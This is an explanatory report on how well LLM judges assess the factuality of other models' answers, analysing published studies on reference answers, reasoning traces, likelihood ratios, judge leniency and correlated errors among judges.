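# Reasoning traces as evidence when an LLM judges the factuality of another model's answer

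## What does the question mean, and what would count as evidence?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that replies to prompts with text, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. People who build or use an LLM need to know how often its answers are right, but human markers are slow and expensive. Many developers therefore use a second LLM, called an LLM judge, to evaluate the output of the first, called the answering model. The judge receives an output with instructions for evaluating it and returns an evaluation. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the practice, gives the general form as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where the judge J takes n candidate outputs and returns a result R, which may be a score, a ranking or a selection. In the simplest case, the judge reads a single answer and either accepts it as correct or rejects it.

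Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, when Toyota first came to the United States. It answered 1958, but the dataset the question came from lists 1957. The listed year is a reference answer, a known correct answer with which a judge can compare the answer under review. With the reference in its prompt, a judge only has to notice that the two years differ. Li and colleagues list inserting references and marking rubrics among the common ways of guiding a judge. Reference-free judging is much harder, because the judge has to decide whether 1958 is true from what it learned in training and whatever else the prompt contains. This is also the usual situation outside the laboratory, since a user who already had the right answer would seldom need to ask.

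The prompt could include the answering model's reasoning. Many recent models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a trace, before they give a final answer. In its trace for the Toyota question, Qwen3-8B wrote that Toyota began exporting cars to the US in the 1950s, proposed 1958, added that some sources might mention 1957 for the initial import, and kept 1958 as the commonly accepted year. A judge that reads this may treat 1958 as better supported than if it had seen only the answer. It may also treat the mention of 1957 as grounds for doubt. Experiments show that including traces changes verdicts, so the question is whether it improves them.

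### The trace and the judge's own reasoning

In this report, a reasoning trace is the reasoning written by the answering model, which the judge receives along with the answer. It is separate from any reasoning the judge writes itself. An experiment on traces has to test whether the judge's verdicts improve when the trace is included.

The judge can also write its own reasoning before it accepts or rejects an answer. The people who rely on the verdict receive this reasoning, and they might want to know whether a judge that writes it reaches correct verdicts more often, and whether it reports the real grounds for the verdict. A judge could reach better verdicts by writing and still misreport why it reached them. Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it reflects what produced the model's output, and the answering model's traces may also be unfaithful.

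A single evaluation can involve both the answering model's reasoning trace and the judge's own reasoning. Tu and colleagues had their judges return verdicts without reasoning, a restriction they attributed to limited computing resources. Their results are therefore evidence about traces but not about the judge's reasoning.

### Raw traces, summaries and rationales

A raw trace is the exact text that the answering model generated before its answer. A summary is a shorter text that some system makes from it. A rationale is a short explanation that comes with an answer, such as a chatbot's reply when someone asks why it said 1958. A model can write a rationale when the answer is already fixed, so the rationale may not describe the steps that led to the answer.

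Most people who evaluate the leading commercial models have to work from a summary or a rationale. As of late 2026, OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning of the models it hosts. Customers can request a summary, but they can't read the items that carry reasoning from one request to the next. Google also returns only summaries for its Gemini 3 and 2.5 series. According to Anthropic's developer page *Thinking*, no setting for the Claude models returns the raw chain of thought (another name for the trace). Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but the newer Claude models leave it out unless the customer asks for it. According to xAI's *Model Capabilities*, some Grok models can return their reasoning in encrypted form, which a customer can send back with a later request. Outsiders can often learn how long the hidden reasoning was, because OpenAI and Google report how many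 tokens (word fragments) it took.

Some developers do release traces. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes an interface that returns the chain of thought in a separate field from the answer. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* covers a family of models that outsiders can run on their own machines, where they can read the raw trace. But customers can't reliably get around the restriction on closed models by telling the model to recite its reasoning in the answer. Anthropic warns that several recent Claude models might refuse such a request, and a model that complied would be writing new text, which might not match the trace.

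This limits what the existing experiments can show. Tu and colleagues took their answers and traces from Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V3.1, and used closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only as judges. A company could presumably run the same experiment on its own hidden traces. People outside the company don't yet know how far a finding about raw traces holds for summaries. A summary of the Toyota trace might well drop the remark about 1957, perhaps the most useful part of the trace.

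### A true answer and sound steps

Factuality here means the truth of the final answer, which experiments measure by whether the answer matches a reference. Tu and colleagues used another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to check for matches, so the truth labels also come from a model, though one that could see the reference. References can also be imprecise. If the Toyota trace is right, 1957 may be the year of the first import and 1958 the year of the first sale, so the correct answer would depend on what "come" means.

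Whether the reasoning is valid, in the loose sense that its steps are true and follow from one another, is a separate question. A model could date Toyota's founding to 1935, two years too early, then add 22 years instead of 20 and get 1957, which matches the reference although both steps are wrong. In the real trace the steps mostly hold, and Qwen3-8B wrote down the listed year before passing over it.

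Tu and colleagues attribute such mismatches to training, since developers typically train reasoning models on whether the final answer is right and don't explicitly supervise the steps. They hold that correct reasoning often implies a correct answer, but flawed reasoning does not necessarily imply a wrong one. They worry most about a correct answer with flawed steps, because a judge that grades the steps will reject it. They also suggest that a judge that strictly followed its instructions would not let the trace affect its verdict, because the instructions concern only the answer. This seems too strong, since a judge asked only about the answer can still use the trace as evidence about it. A historian checking a date may reasonably look at how the chronicler arrived at it, and Tu and colleagues themselves allow that a trace may carry useful signals.

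### False acceptance, false rejection and the likelihood ratio

The cleanest way to test a trace's effect is to keep the question, answer and judge the same and change only whether the prompt includes the trace. Tu and colleagues write the judge's verdict on answer a to question q as J(q, a) without the trace and J(q, a, r) with the trace r. Each verdict is 1 if the judge accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. The difference between the two shows whether the trace changed the verdict, but a change from rejection to acceptance corrects a mistake if the answer is correct and introduces one if the answer is wrong. Changes therefore need to be counted separately for correct and wrong answers.

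The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. The false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. The likelihood ratio combines the two and measures how much an acceptance tells the user:

LR = P(accepts | correct) / P(accepts | wrong)

A ratio of 1 means that the judge accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate, so its acceptance is no evidence of whether an answer is correct. Multiplying the ratio by the odds that an answer was correct before the verdict gives the odds that it is correct once the judge has accepted it.

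In an invented batch of 1,000 answers, 300 are correct. Without the trace, the judge accepts 90% of the correct answers and 45% of the wrong ones, so it is twice as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one. Acceptance therefore doubles the odds that an answer is correct from 3:7 to 6:7, or a probability of 46%. With the trace, the two acceptance rates rise to 95% and 86%.

| Invented example | Without the trace | With the trace |
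|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted, of 300 | 270 | 285 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 700 | 315 | 602 |
| Pass rate (share of all answers accepted) | 58.5% | 88.7% |
| Agreement (share of verdicts that match the truth) | 65.5% | 38.3% |
| Likelihood ratio of an acceptance | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Accepted answers that are correct | 46% | 32% |

The judge now wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers, down from 10%. But an acceptance has become almost useless as evidence, because it raises the chance that an answer is correct only from 30% to 32%.

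Agreement falls in this batch when the judge sees the trace, but it depends heavily on how many of the answers are correct. A judge that rejected all 1,000 answers unread would score 70%, higher than either column. If 940 of the answers had been correct instead of 300, the same acceptance rates would have made agreement appear to improve, from 87.9% without the trace to 90.1% with it. The likelihood ratio is the same in both batches, 2.0 without the trace and 1.1 with it, because it compares the acceptance rate among correct answers with the rate among wrong ones.

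The ratio might also fall because the judge became more lenient, without any loss of information. If the judge in the example worked without the trace and then accepted a random three quarters of the answers it had rejected, it would accept 97.5% of the correct answers and about 86% of the wrong ones. That is more of the correct answers than it accepted with the trace, and practically the same share of the wrong ones, so the judge with the trace has lost some of its ability to tell them apart.

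Published figures often need conversion before such a comparison is possible. Tu and colleagues define "overconfidence" as the proportion of incorrect answers that the judge accepts, and "conservativeness" as the proportion of correct answers that it rejects, but the numbers they report are shares of all answers. When Qwen3-8B judged without traces on Natural Questions, the collection that supplied the Toyota question, 23.2% of the answers were correct, overconfidence was 38.2%, conservativeness was 3.6% and agreement was 58.2%. The last three figures sum to 100%, so they must all have the same denominator. Dividing 38.2 by the 76.8% of answers that were wrong gives a false acceptance rate of about 50%, and dividing 3.6 by 23.2 gives a false rejection rate of about 16%. These rates give a likelihood ratio of about 1.7.

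### Why extra information should not hurt

It may seem odd that a judge could do worse with more to go on. An ideal reasoner could not, at least in expectation. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967, in a short paper called *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. Let v be the verdict, accept or reject, let u(v) be how well that verdict turns out, and let r range over the traces that the judge might see. Then

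Σ P(r) · max E[u(v) | r] ≥ max E[u(v)]

where each maximum is over the possible verdicts and the sum is over the possible traces. The right-hand side is the value of the best single verdict without the trace. On the left, the reasoner sees the trace and then picks the best verdict for that trace. Since it can always pick the verdict it would have given anyway, it cannot expect to do worse, and it expects to do better whenever some possible trace would change its verdict for good reason.

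Suppose that an ideal reasoner gives an answer a 46% chance of being correct. It rejects the answer and expects to be right 54% of the time. Half of the traces for such answers are hesitant and lower its estimate to 26%, while the other half are assured and raise it to 66%. If the reasoner rejects after hesitant traces, it is right 74% of the time, and if it accepts after assured ones, it is right 66% of the time, for an average of 70%. If the traces had moved its estimate only to 44% and 48%, it would have rejected every time and still been right 54% of the time.

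The theorem holds only if the information is free and the reasoner updates its probabilities correctly on what it sees. Its guarantee is about the results the reasoner expects, and it extends to actual results over many cases only if the reasoner's probabilities match the real frequencies. A single trace can still mislead an ideal reasoner. If wrong answers come with confident prose as often as correct ones do, the reasoner must know this and give the confidence no weight.

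An LLM judge may not meet these conditions. Tu and colleagues argue that evaluating a chain of reasoning typically takes more ability than judging a final answer, because the judge has to verify many intermediate steps, and that a model that struggles with the answer is unlikely to assess the reasoning reliably. Suppose a trace lowers a judge's likelihood ratio from 2 to 1.1. Good's result implies that the judge must be weighing the trace badly, since it could have kept its ratio of 2 by ignoring the trace. The trace may still be useful, and a better judge might have used it to raise the ratio.

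## How well can a judge check facts when it has no correct answer to compare with?

A judge without a reference may recall the year Toyota came to the United States and compare it with the answer's 1958. If the question needs working out, such as the expense on a lease, the judge can try to solve it and compare results. Either way, it has to produce something like the correct answer before it can check the one it was given. When it can't, it has to go by how plausible the answer sounds.

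A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that a judge knows the answers to a share k of the questions, in the sense that it would answer them correctly if asked, and that it makes no mistakes on those. On all other questions it accepts a share g of the answers, whether they are right or wrong. It then accepts correct answers at the rate k + (1 − k)g and wrong ones at the rate (1 − k)g, so its likelihood ratio is

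LR = 1 + k / ((1 − k)g)

A judge that knows 40% of the answers and accepts half of those it can't check has a ratio of 2.3. If it knew 80%, the ratio would be 9. If it still knew 40% but accepted 90% of the answers it couldn't check, the ratio would fall to 1.7. The rates worked out earlier for Qwen3-8B on Natural Questions fit a judge that knows about 35% of the answers and accepts about three quarters of the rest.

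Real judges have also learned some false information, which this model of a judge leaves out. A judge that has wrongly learned that Toyota arrived in 1958 will accept that date as readily as a correct one. If the judge and the answering model are the same model, or were trained on mostly the same texts, the judge will tend to have learned the same errors it has to catch.

### Questions the judge cannot answer itself

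*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a judge's verdicts depend on its ability to answer the question. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full reference answers. For example, one question asks how an accounting standard treats short leases, and its follow-up asks how a particular telephone lease would affect a company's 2023 accounts. Each question and answer took about an hour to write and check. Krumdick and colleagues added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older test set with reference answers written by GPT-4. They rewrote 15 of those 40 references because the answer was wrong or the reasoning behind a right answer was invalid.

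Six models answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 answers. Three people graded each answer against the reference and marked it wrong if any part was wrong. Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 14% of answers on which the graders reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges. In one task the judge read a single answer and called it correct or incorrect, and in the other it picked the correct answer from a pair. The judges could reason before deciding, and the majority of five attempts counted as the verdict. Because every judge had also answered the questions, Krumdick and colleagues knew which ones it had answered correctly.

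They measured how well the judges agreed with the human graders by Cohen's κ, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of verdicts that match, and Pₑ is the share that would match if the judge and the graders each kept their usual acceptance rate but decided independently. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In the invented batch of 1,000 answers from the previous section, the judge has a κ of 0.35 without the trace and 0.06 with it. A judge that rejected all 1,000 answers unread would agree with the graders on 70% of them but have a κ of 0.

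Without a reference, the judges agreed closely with the experts only on questions they had answered correctly themselves. Krumdick and colleagues give a breakdown for the questions that GPT-4o could answer:

| Reference in the judge's prompt | κ where the judge had answered correctly | κ where the judge had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a human expert | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Written by GPT-4o, verified as correct | 0.66 | 0.52 |
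| None | 0.56 | 0.22 |

Difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the result. The questions a judge gets wrong may be harder to grade, and the first row partly supports this, since κ falls by 0.17 even when the judge has an expert's answer to compare with. But κ falls twice as much, by 0.34, when the judge has no reference.

A judge can answer the question first and then grade against its own answer, but this doesn't give it any knowledge it lacked. Krumdick and colleagues also tested this approach. In the task with pairs of answers, GPT-4o's κ fell from 0.86 to 0.16 when it used its own answers as references for questions it could not answer. That is close to chance, although every pair contained one correct and one wrong answer.

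Such questions were common. GPT-4o, the best of the six models on the finance questions, answered only 68.1% of them correctly, and Llama 3.3 70B answered 46.3%. Krumdick and colleagues report that a small judge with an expert's reference, Qwen 2.5 7B, could judge the same answers better than GPT-4o could without one. Newer models would know more of this material, but people will also want to check their answers to harder questions, and the judge may again know too little to do so.

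### How much a reference adds

In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how much a reference answer helps a wider range of judges. They took 1,000 questions in mathematics, logic and general reasoning from 41 sources and paired each with one correct and one wrong response. At least two people checked every response. Twelve judges then assessed the responses, once with the reference answer in the prompt and once without. The table shows how closely six of these judges agreed with the human labels.

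| Judge | With a reference | Without a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.0% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 93.8% | 80.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 44.2% | 44.5% |

Half of the responses were correct, so random guessing would score 50%. Without the reference, eleven of the twelve judges lost between 5.6 and 19 percentage points. The twelfth, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, scored below 50% with or without it. No judge scored above 80.2% without a reference, and Qwen3-235B-A22B scored little more than a point higher than Qwen3-32B, although it is about seven times the size. If Qwen3-32B was equally likely to misjudge correct and wrong responses, losing the reference cut its likelihood ratio from about 23 to about 3.7.

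These figures are only a rough guide to how well a judge checks facts. A judge can in principle work out the answer to a maths problem from the question alone, but it can't work out a date it never learned. The judges in VerifyBench also read whole responses, which may include the working, so the right-hand column does not show how well they would judge an answer without it.

The gain was smaller in a study of more general tasks. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 11 open models to choose the better of two outputs, and counted how often they chose the one people preferred. The five datasets cover following instructions, conversation and summarizing, where truth is only one of several things that make an output better. GPT-4o, which was stronger than any of the judges, wrote most of the references.

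With a plain prompt and no reference, the judges matched the human choice 72.3% of the time on average, and other prompts without an outside reference scored between 71.2% and 74.6%. With a reference and detailed instructions on how to use it, they reached 79.1%. The instructions seem to have mattered a good deal. When Shi and colleagues put GPT-4o's reference into an older prompt with little guidance on how to use it, the judges scored 74.0%. The same prompt with the judge's own answer as the reference scored 73.3%, so replacing a weaker model's answer with GPT-4o's added less than a point. A prompt focused mainly on which output was more similar to the reference did much better, at 77.7%. Much of the benefit appears to come from having the judge compare the outputs with the reference, which it may not do unless instructed to.

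### References that contradict the judge's memory

A judge with a reference may still rely on its memory. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Judging Against the Reference* by giving thirteen judges deliberately wrong references. They took questions from four datasets, including Natural Questions and SciQ, a set of science questions, and swapped each reference for something else of the same type. When the correct answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, a random swap produced Joyce John II, who is not a footballer, and a plausible swap produced Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. They kept only swaps that conflicted with what the judges believed.

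For each question they then prepared two answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the swapped reference. The judge had to say whether an answer was correct according to the reference in its prompt. This is an easy task, and a judge that followed the instruction would do equally well with either reference. GPT-4o scored 98.5% on SciQ with the original references and 49.8% with random swaps. With plausible swaps its score fell less, from 99.1% to 77.1%.

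Half of the answers matched the reference in the prompt, so a judge that rejected every answer would score 50%, and GPT-4o scored very close to that with random swaps. Lee and colleagues also report that the judges did especially badly when the reference and the answer were both swapped, which means they rejected answers that clearly matched the reference. A judge would behave in much the same way if it accepted only answers that agreed with both the reference and its own memory.

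Two further tests support memory as the explanation. Lee and colleagues took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and used its own wrong answers as the swapped references. The loss of accuracy almost disappeared, although these references were no more correct than the others. In the second test, judges followed a swapped reference less often when it named a famous person than when it named an obscure one. Larger models were not consistently better, and asking a judge to reason step by step did not solve the problem.

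The failure is widespread among the judges Lee and colleagues tested but not inevitable, since some newer judges lost far less accuracy. The paper says every judge lost a substantial amount, but its own figures show GPT-5 losing at most 2.8 points on any dataset. On SciQ with random swaps, the ordinary version of Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points, while a version that reasons before it answers lost 13.8.

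Ignoring the reference is also a failure only by the standard of the experiment, since a judge that refuses to accept Joyce John II as a great goalkeeper is factually correct. Ignoring a reference can be useful when the reference is wrong, and more than a third of the MT-Bench references were at least partly wrong. It does harm when the reference is right and the judge's memory is wrong or out of date. A judge with a false belief has no easy way to determine whether the error is in the reference or in its own memory.

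There is also some evidence that judges follow references that are wrong. Krumdick and colleagues had people edit the expert references so that they looked the same but led to a wrong final answer. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' κ was 0.46 overall without a reference and 0.21 with a wrong one. The judges must often have followed the wrong reference, since κ would not have fallen if they had ignored it. The two studies' results may differ because the judges had memorized the SciQ answers more firmly. SciQ asks about well-known scientific facts, while many of the finance questions need a calculation on invented figures, so no model could have stored the answers. If so, judges depend most on a reference when they have the least stored knowledge of the answer, which is also when they are least able to detect that the reference is wrong.

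### Why agreement among judges is weak evidence

If several judges with no reference answer agree on a verdict, they may all be correct or they may all have made the same mistake. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2024) found that the majority vote of three judges was usually closer to human verdicts than a single judge's verdict was. Those judges had the reference answer, so the result doesn't show whether voting helps without one.

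The model from the start of this section shows how large the difference can be. Suppose three judges each know the correct answer to 40% of the questions and accept half of the answers they can't check, and 30% of the answers under review are correct. If one judge accepts an answer, the chance that it is correct rises from 30% to 50%. The table shows what happens when all three accept it.

| How the judges' errors relate | Likelihood ratio when all three accept | Chance that the answer is correct | How often all three agree |
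|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of one another | 12.7 | 84% | 37% |
| Same known answers, separate guesses | 6.3 | 73% | 55% |
| Same known answers, same guesses | 2.3 | 50% | 100% |

If the judges err independently, their likelihood ratios multiply, so three ratios of 7/3 (about 2.3) combine to 12.7. If the judges know the same things and guess in the same way, they always agree, and three are no better than one. A high rate of agreement therefore can't show that a panel is reliable, and it may mean that its members add little to each other.

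Models that learned from overlapping text and were then trained in similar ways are likely to share many of their errors. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, looked for signs of this by comparing how judges and people scored the same answers. One of their datasets contains 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five judges, among them GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored each answer on three criteria. The researchers then calculated the correlations between pairs of raters' scores, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together.

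| Criterion | Judge with judge | Person with person | Judge with person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations (invented content) | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the first two criteria, the judges agreed with each other about as well as people agreed with each other, but they agreed with people much less. The judges seem to have shared a standard that people did not. On task quality, which concerns whether an answer meets requirements that a rater can check, the correlation between judges and people reached 88% of the correlation between one person and another, compared with 58% and 66% for the other two criteria. The answers, judges and human raters were the same for all three criteria, so the higher percentage must come from the criterion.

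Mukherjee and colleagues class hallucinations, the criterion closest to factuality, as subjective rather than as part of task quality, even though a fact can normally be checked. The judges did poorly on this criterion, and the human raters agreed with one another only moderately. The study had no independent record of which claims were true, so some of the gap between judges and people may be due to human error. That limits what the result shows about facts, but the result does show that judges can agree with each other for reasons that people don't share.

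In a second dataset, of medical advice in three Indian languages, judges chose the better of two answers. Average agreement (κ) was 0.445 between judges and 0.128 between judges and people. Mukherjee and colleagues found that combining judges brought the result closer to what the judges had in common, but not to the human scores. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but not errors that all the judges make.

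Agreement between judges can also rise because they become more accurate. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, two judges agreed on 76.6% of choices without a reference and 81.4% with one, and their accuracy rose too. The references were evidently good enough to move the judges towards the human choice. But if GPT-4o had made a mistake in a reference, all 11 judges would have read it, and they might well have agreed more while being wrong.

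### Lenient and strict judges

In the simple model, a judge's leniency is g, the share of answers it accepts when it can't check them. Most of the evidence suggests that judges tend to be lenient about correctness. Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Unjamming Deferrals*. They had built a chatbot to answer university students' questions about postponing an exam, using a compressed version of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that the university could host itself. Three people scored its answers to 43 test questions for correctness on a scale from 0 to 2, and so did GPT-5.4.

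The judge, GPT-5.4, gave an average score of 1.442, while the three people gave 1.240. The highest average from any one person was 1.302. The judge and the human consensus gave the same score on only 18 of the 43 questions (κ = 0.144). The judge's prompt included the policy passages that the chatbot had retrieved, so it did not have to work from memory alone. Its average score for whether those passages supported the answer was almost the same as the human average (1.667 against 1.632).

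Farinas and colleagues also tested the uncompressed version of the same model, which ran on a different service. The human average for correctness rose by 0.194 to 1.434, while the judge's average over three runs rose by only 0.039 to 1.481. A university that relied on the judge would have seen almost no difference between the two set-ups, even though its students would have received noticeably worse answers from the cheaper, compressed model. These numbers are rough because there were only 43 questions, and the judge's small gain is within the variation between its runs. But the pattern is what one would expect from a lenient judge, which errs mostly by accepting wrong answers and so overrates a model more when the model gives more of them.

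Judges can be lenient even when they have a reference answer. *Judging the Judges* (2024) described judges as lenient, and also reported that many sometimes failed to recognize an answer that matched the reference word for word. Yan and colleagues saw similar leniency when they built a harder version of their test from responses on which five strong judges, all given the reference, had split three to two. Of the 1,000 responses they kept, 709 were wrong, which they attributed to a tendency of larger models to accept wrong answers.

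*Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports an exception. It compares a judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with those of human raters. The raters found 72% of the answers correct. The judge rejected 15% of these and accepted only about 3% of the wrong ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 26. It mainly erred by rejecting true answers that left out detail. The human raters worked from official answers, and the judge probably did too, since it would otherwise have had little basis for calling an answer incomplete. Access to those answers may partly explain both its accuracy and its strictness. A judge used for a new task could be too strict or too lenient, so people should label a sample of the answers first.

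## Do verdicts get better when the judge sees the answering model's reasoning?

A judge that can't check an answer from memory might do better if it could see how the answering model arrived at it. Tu and colleagues tested this in a study presented at the July 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They had four models answer questions in one or a few words. Three were Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the fourth was the far larger DeepSeek-V3.1. They took 500 questions from each of four collections. Natural Questions contains questions about single facts, HotpotQA contains questions that require combining several facts, GSM8K contains school word problems, and MATH500 contains harder problems from competitions.

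Tu and colleagues used ten models as judges. They count GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as strong because of their size and how well they answer questions themselves. The other seven, which they count as weak, are the three Qwen3 models, two Llama 3.1 models from Meta, and GLM-4-32B and GLM-4-Z1-32B from Zhipu.

A judge read a question and an answer. It had to reply "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, and the researchers counted "uncertain" as a rejection. It then assessed the same answers with the reasoning traces in the prompt and a sentence explaining which part was the reasoning and which was the answer.

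### Agreement with and without the trace

The table shows how the ten judges did on Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions. Only 23.2% of those answers were correct. Tu and colleagues report the agreement figures but no likelihood ratios, so the ratios here were calculated from their error figures.

| Judge | Agreement without the trace | Agreement with the trace | Likelihood ratio without | Likelihood ratio with |
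|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2% | 33.2% | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.0% | 36.4% | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.4% | 36.8% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.6% | 28.4% | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.0% | 41.4% | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| GLM-4-32B | 52.0% | 35.8% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 79.4% | 52.8% | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 74.0% | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4% | 76.2% | 2.0 | 3.2 |
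| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 84.0% | 3.2 | 7.4 |

All seven weak judges did worse with the trace on both measures, because they accepted more answers and most of the answers were wrong. The trace raised the share of answers Qwen3-8B accepted from 57.8% to 88.0%. The trace made almost no difference to GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude accepted fewer answers with the trace and agreed with the labels more often.

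GLM-4-Z1-32B doesn't fit the division into weak and strong judges. Without the trace, it had the highest agreement of the ten judges and a higher likelihood ratio than Claude. Adding the trace lowered its agreement by 26.6 points, the largest drop of any judge.

The results on HotpotQA were similar for the weak judges. The strong ones became more cautious without becoming more accurate. GPT-4o's agreement was 78.8% without the trace and 78.4% with it, and DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 78.6% to 76.8%. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 62% of the correct answers without the trace and 32% with it. (Claude's published figures for this set partly repeat those of Llama 3.1 8B, so they can't be used.)

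### Which verdicts changed

Tu and colleagues also compared individual verdicts with and without the trace. More than half stayed the same. When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers to Natural Questions, most of the verdicts that changed went from correctly rejecting a wrong answer to accepting it. Without the trace, it correctly rejected 38.6% of all the answers. Seeing the trace reversed nearly nine in ten of those rejections, or 34.0% of all the answers.

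The traces did little to help the judge tell wrong answers from correct ones. With the trace, it rejected 55 wrong answers instead of 193, and 5 correct answers instead of 18. Both numbers fell by about 72%, so the judge would have done equally well if it had ignored the traces and accepted a random 72% of the answers it would otherwise have rejected.

Claude mostly changed its verdicts in the other direction, from accepting to rejecting. With the trace, it rejected 83 wrong answers that it had accepted without it, and newly accepted only three. But it also rejected 51 of the 116 correct answers with the trace, compared with 11 without it.

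Some of these changes may be chance. The models ran at a temperature of 0.6, which makes their output partly random, and Tu and colleagues don't report how often a judge changes its verdict when given the same prompt twice. On GSM8K, the strong judge in this analysis, apparently Claude again, switched from accepting to rejecting 14% of the answers, all of them correct. Yet Claude rejected fewer correct answers overall with the trace than without it, so it must have switched from rejecting to accepting on even more of them. Such frequent changes in both directions may simply mean that the judge's verdicts were uncertain.

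### Models that judge their own answers

A model might be especially inclined to believe its own reasoning. To test this, Tu and colleagues had each Qwen3 model answer questions from Natural Questions and then immediately say whether its answer was correct. They compared its pass rate with the same model's pass rate as a separate judge.

| Model | Judging straight after answering | Separate judge, with the trace | Separate judge, without the trace |
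|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.4% | 61.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.5% | 70.9% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.5% | 83.9% | 85.1% |

The two smaller models accepted about as many answers when judging right after answering as they did when given the trace as separate judges. They accepted fewer when they couldn't see the reasoning. This suggests that seeing the reasoning affects how many answers they accept more than having written it does. Qwen3-32B doesn't support this conclusion, since it accepted slightly more answers without the trace than with it.

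This experiment also raises doubts about the size of the main effect. It must have used a different sample, because 36.6% of Qwen3-8B's answers were correct instead of 23.2%, and some of the percentages can't be shares of 500. In this sample, the trace hardly affected Qwen3-8B's judgments of those answers. Its agreement was 63.4% without the trace and 63.3% with it, and its likelihood ratio was 1.7 both times. Qwen3-32B's agreement rose from 54.9% to 62.3% with the trace. In yet another sample, which Tu and colleagues used for experiments with altered traces, the effect was large again, and Qwen3-8B's pass rate rose from 63.0% to 91.0%. The same model's reasoning can apparently sway the same judge a great deal or hardly at all, and the paper doesn't explain why.

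### Traces from a stronger model

How much the strong judges improved depended heavily on which model wrote the answers. The next table shows their agreement on Natural Questions without and with the trace.

| Answering model (share of answers correct) | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (23.2%) | 74.0% to 74.0% | 63.4% to 76.2% | 75.8% to 84.0% |
| Qwen3-14B (31.2%) | 73.6% to 70.2% | 62.8% to 61.8% | 77.2% to 77.2% |
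| Qwen3-32B (35.6%) | 74.6% to 72.0% | 64.0% to 67.4% | 73.0% to 70.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (46.4%) | 88.0% to 51.6% | 80.4% to 49.0% | 90.0% to 55.8% |

Agreement rose in three of the twelve comparisons and fell in seven. Both large gains were on Qwen3-8B's answers. The abstract of Tu and colleagues' conference paper says that stronger judges are more selective and sometimes more accurate, but it doesn't mention the last row of the table, where all three did much worse.

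When GPT-4o judged DeepSeek-V3.1's answers, it accepted 17% of the wrong ones without the reasoning traces and 87% with them. Calculated as before, its likelihood ratio fell from 5.5 to 1.1. The share of its accepted answers that were correct fell from 83% to 49%, barely above the 46.4% for the whole batch. Agreement also fell by at least 25 points for each of the three weak judges that assessed these answers.

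Claude's likelihood ratio fell from 7.9 to 1.2. It accepted 63% of the wrong answers, up from 12%, and 78% of the correct ones, down from 92%. Greater leniency alone doesn't explain this change, because it would have raised both rates.

The judges rejected most of the wrong answers when they saw them without the traces, so the answers alone were not especially convincing. DeepSeek-V3.1 rejected 82% of its own wrong answers without the traces, but only 6% with them. Tu and colleagues suggest that its reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong, but they did not test this explanation on DeepSeek-V3.1's traces. The questions may also have differed between batches, so the answering model might not be the only reason the rows differ. But different questions can't explain the fall within the last row, because each pair of figures compares the same answers with and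 without the traces.

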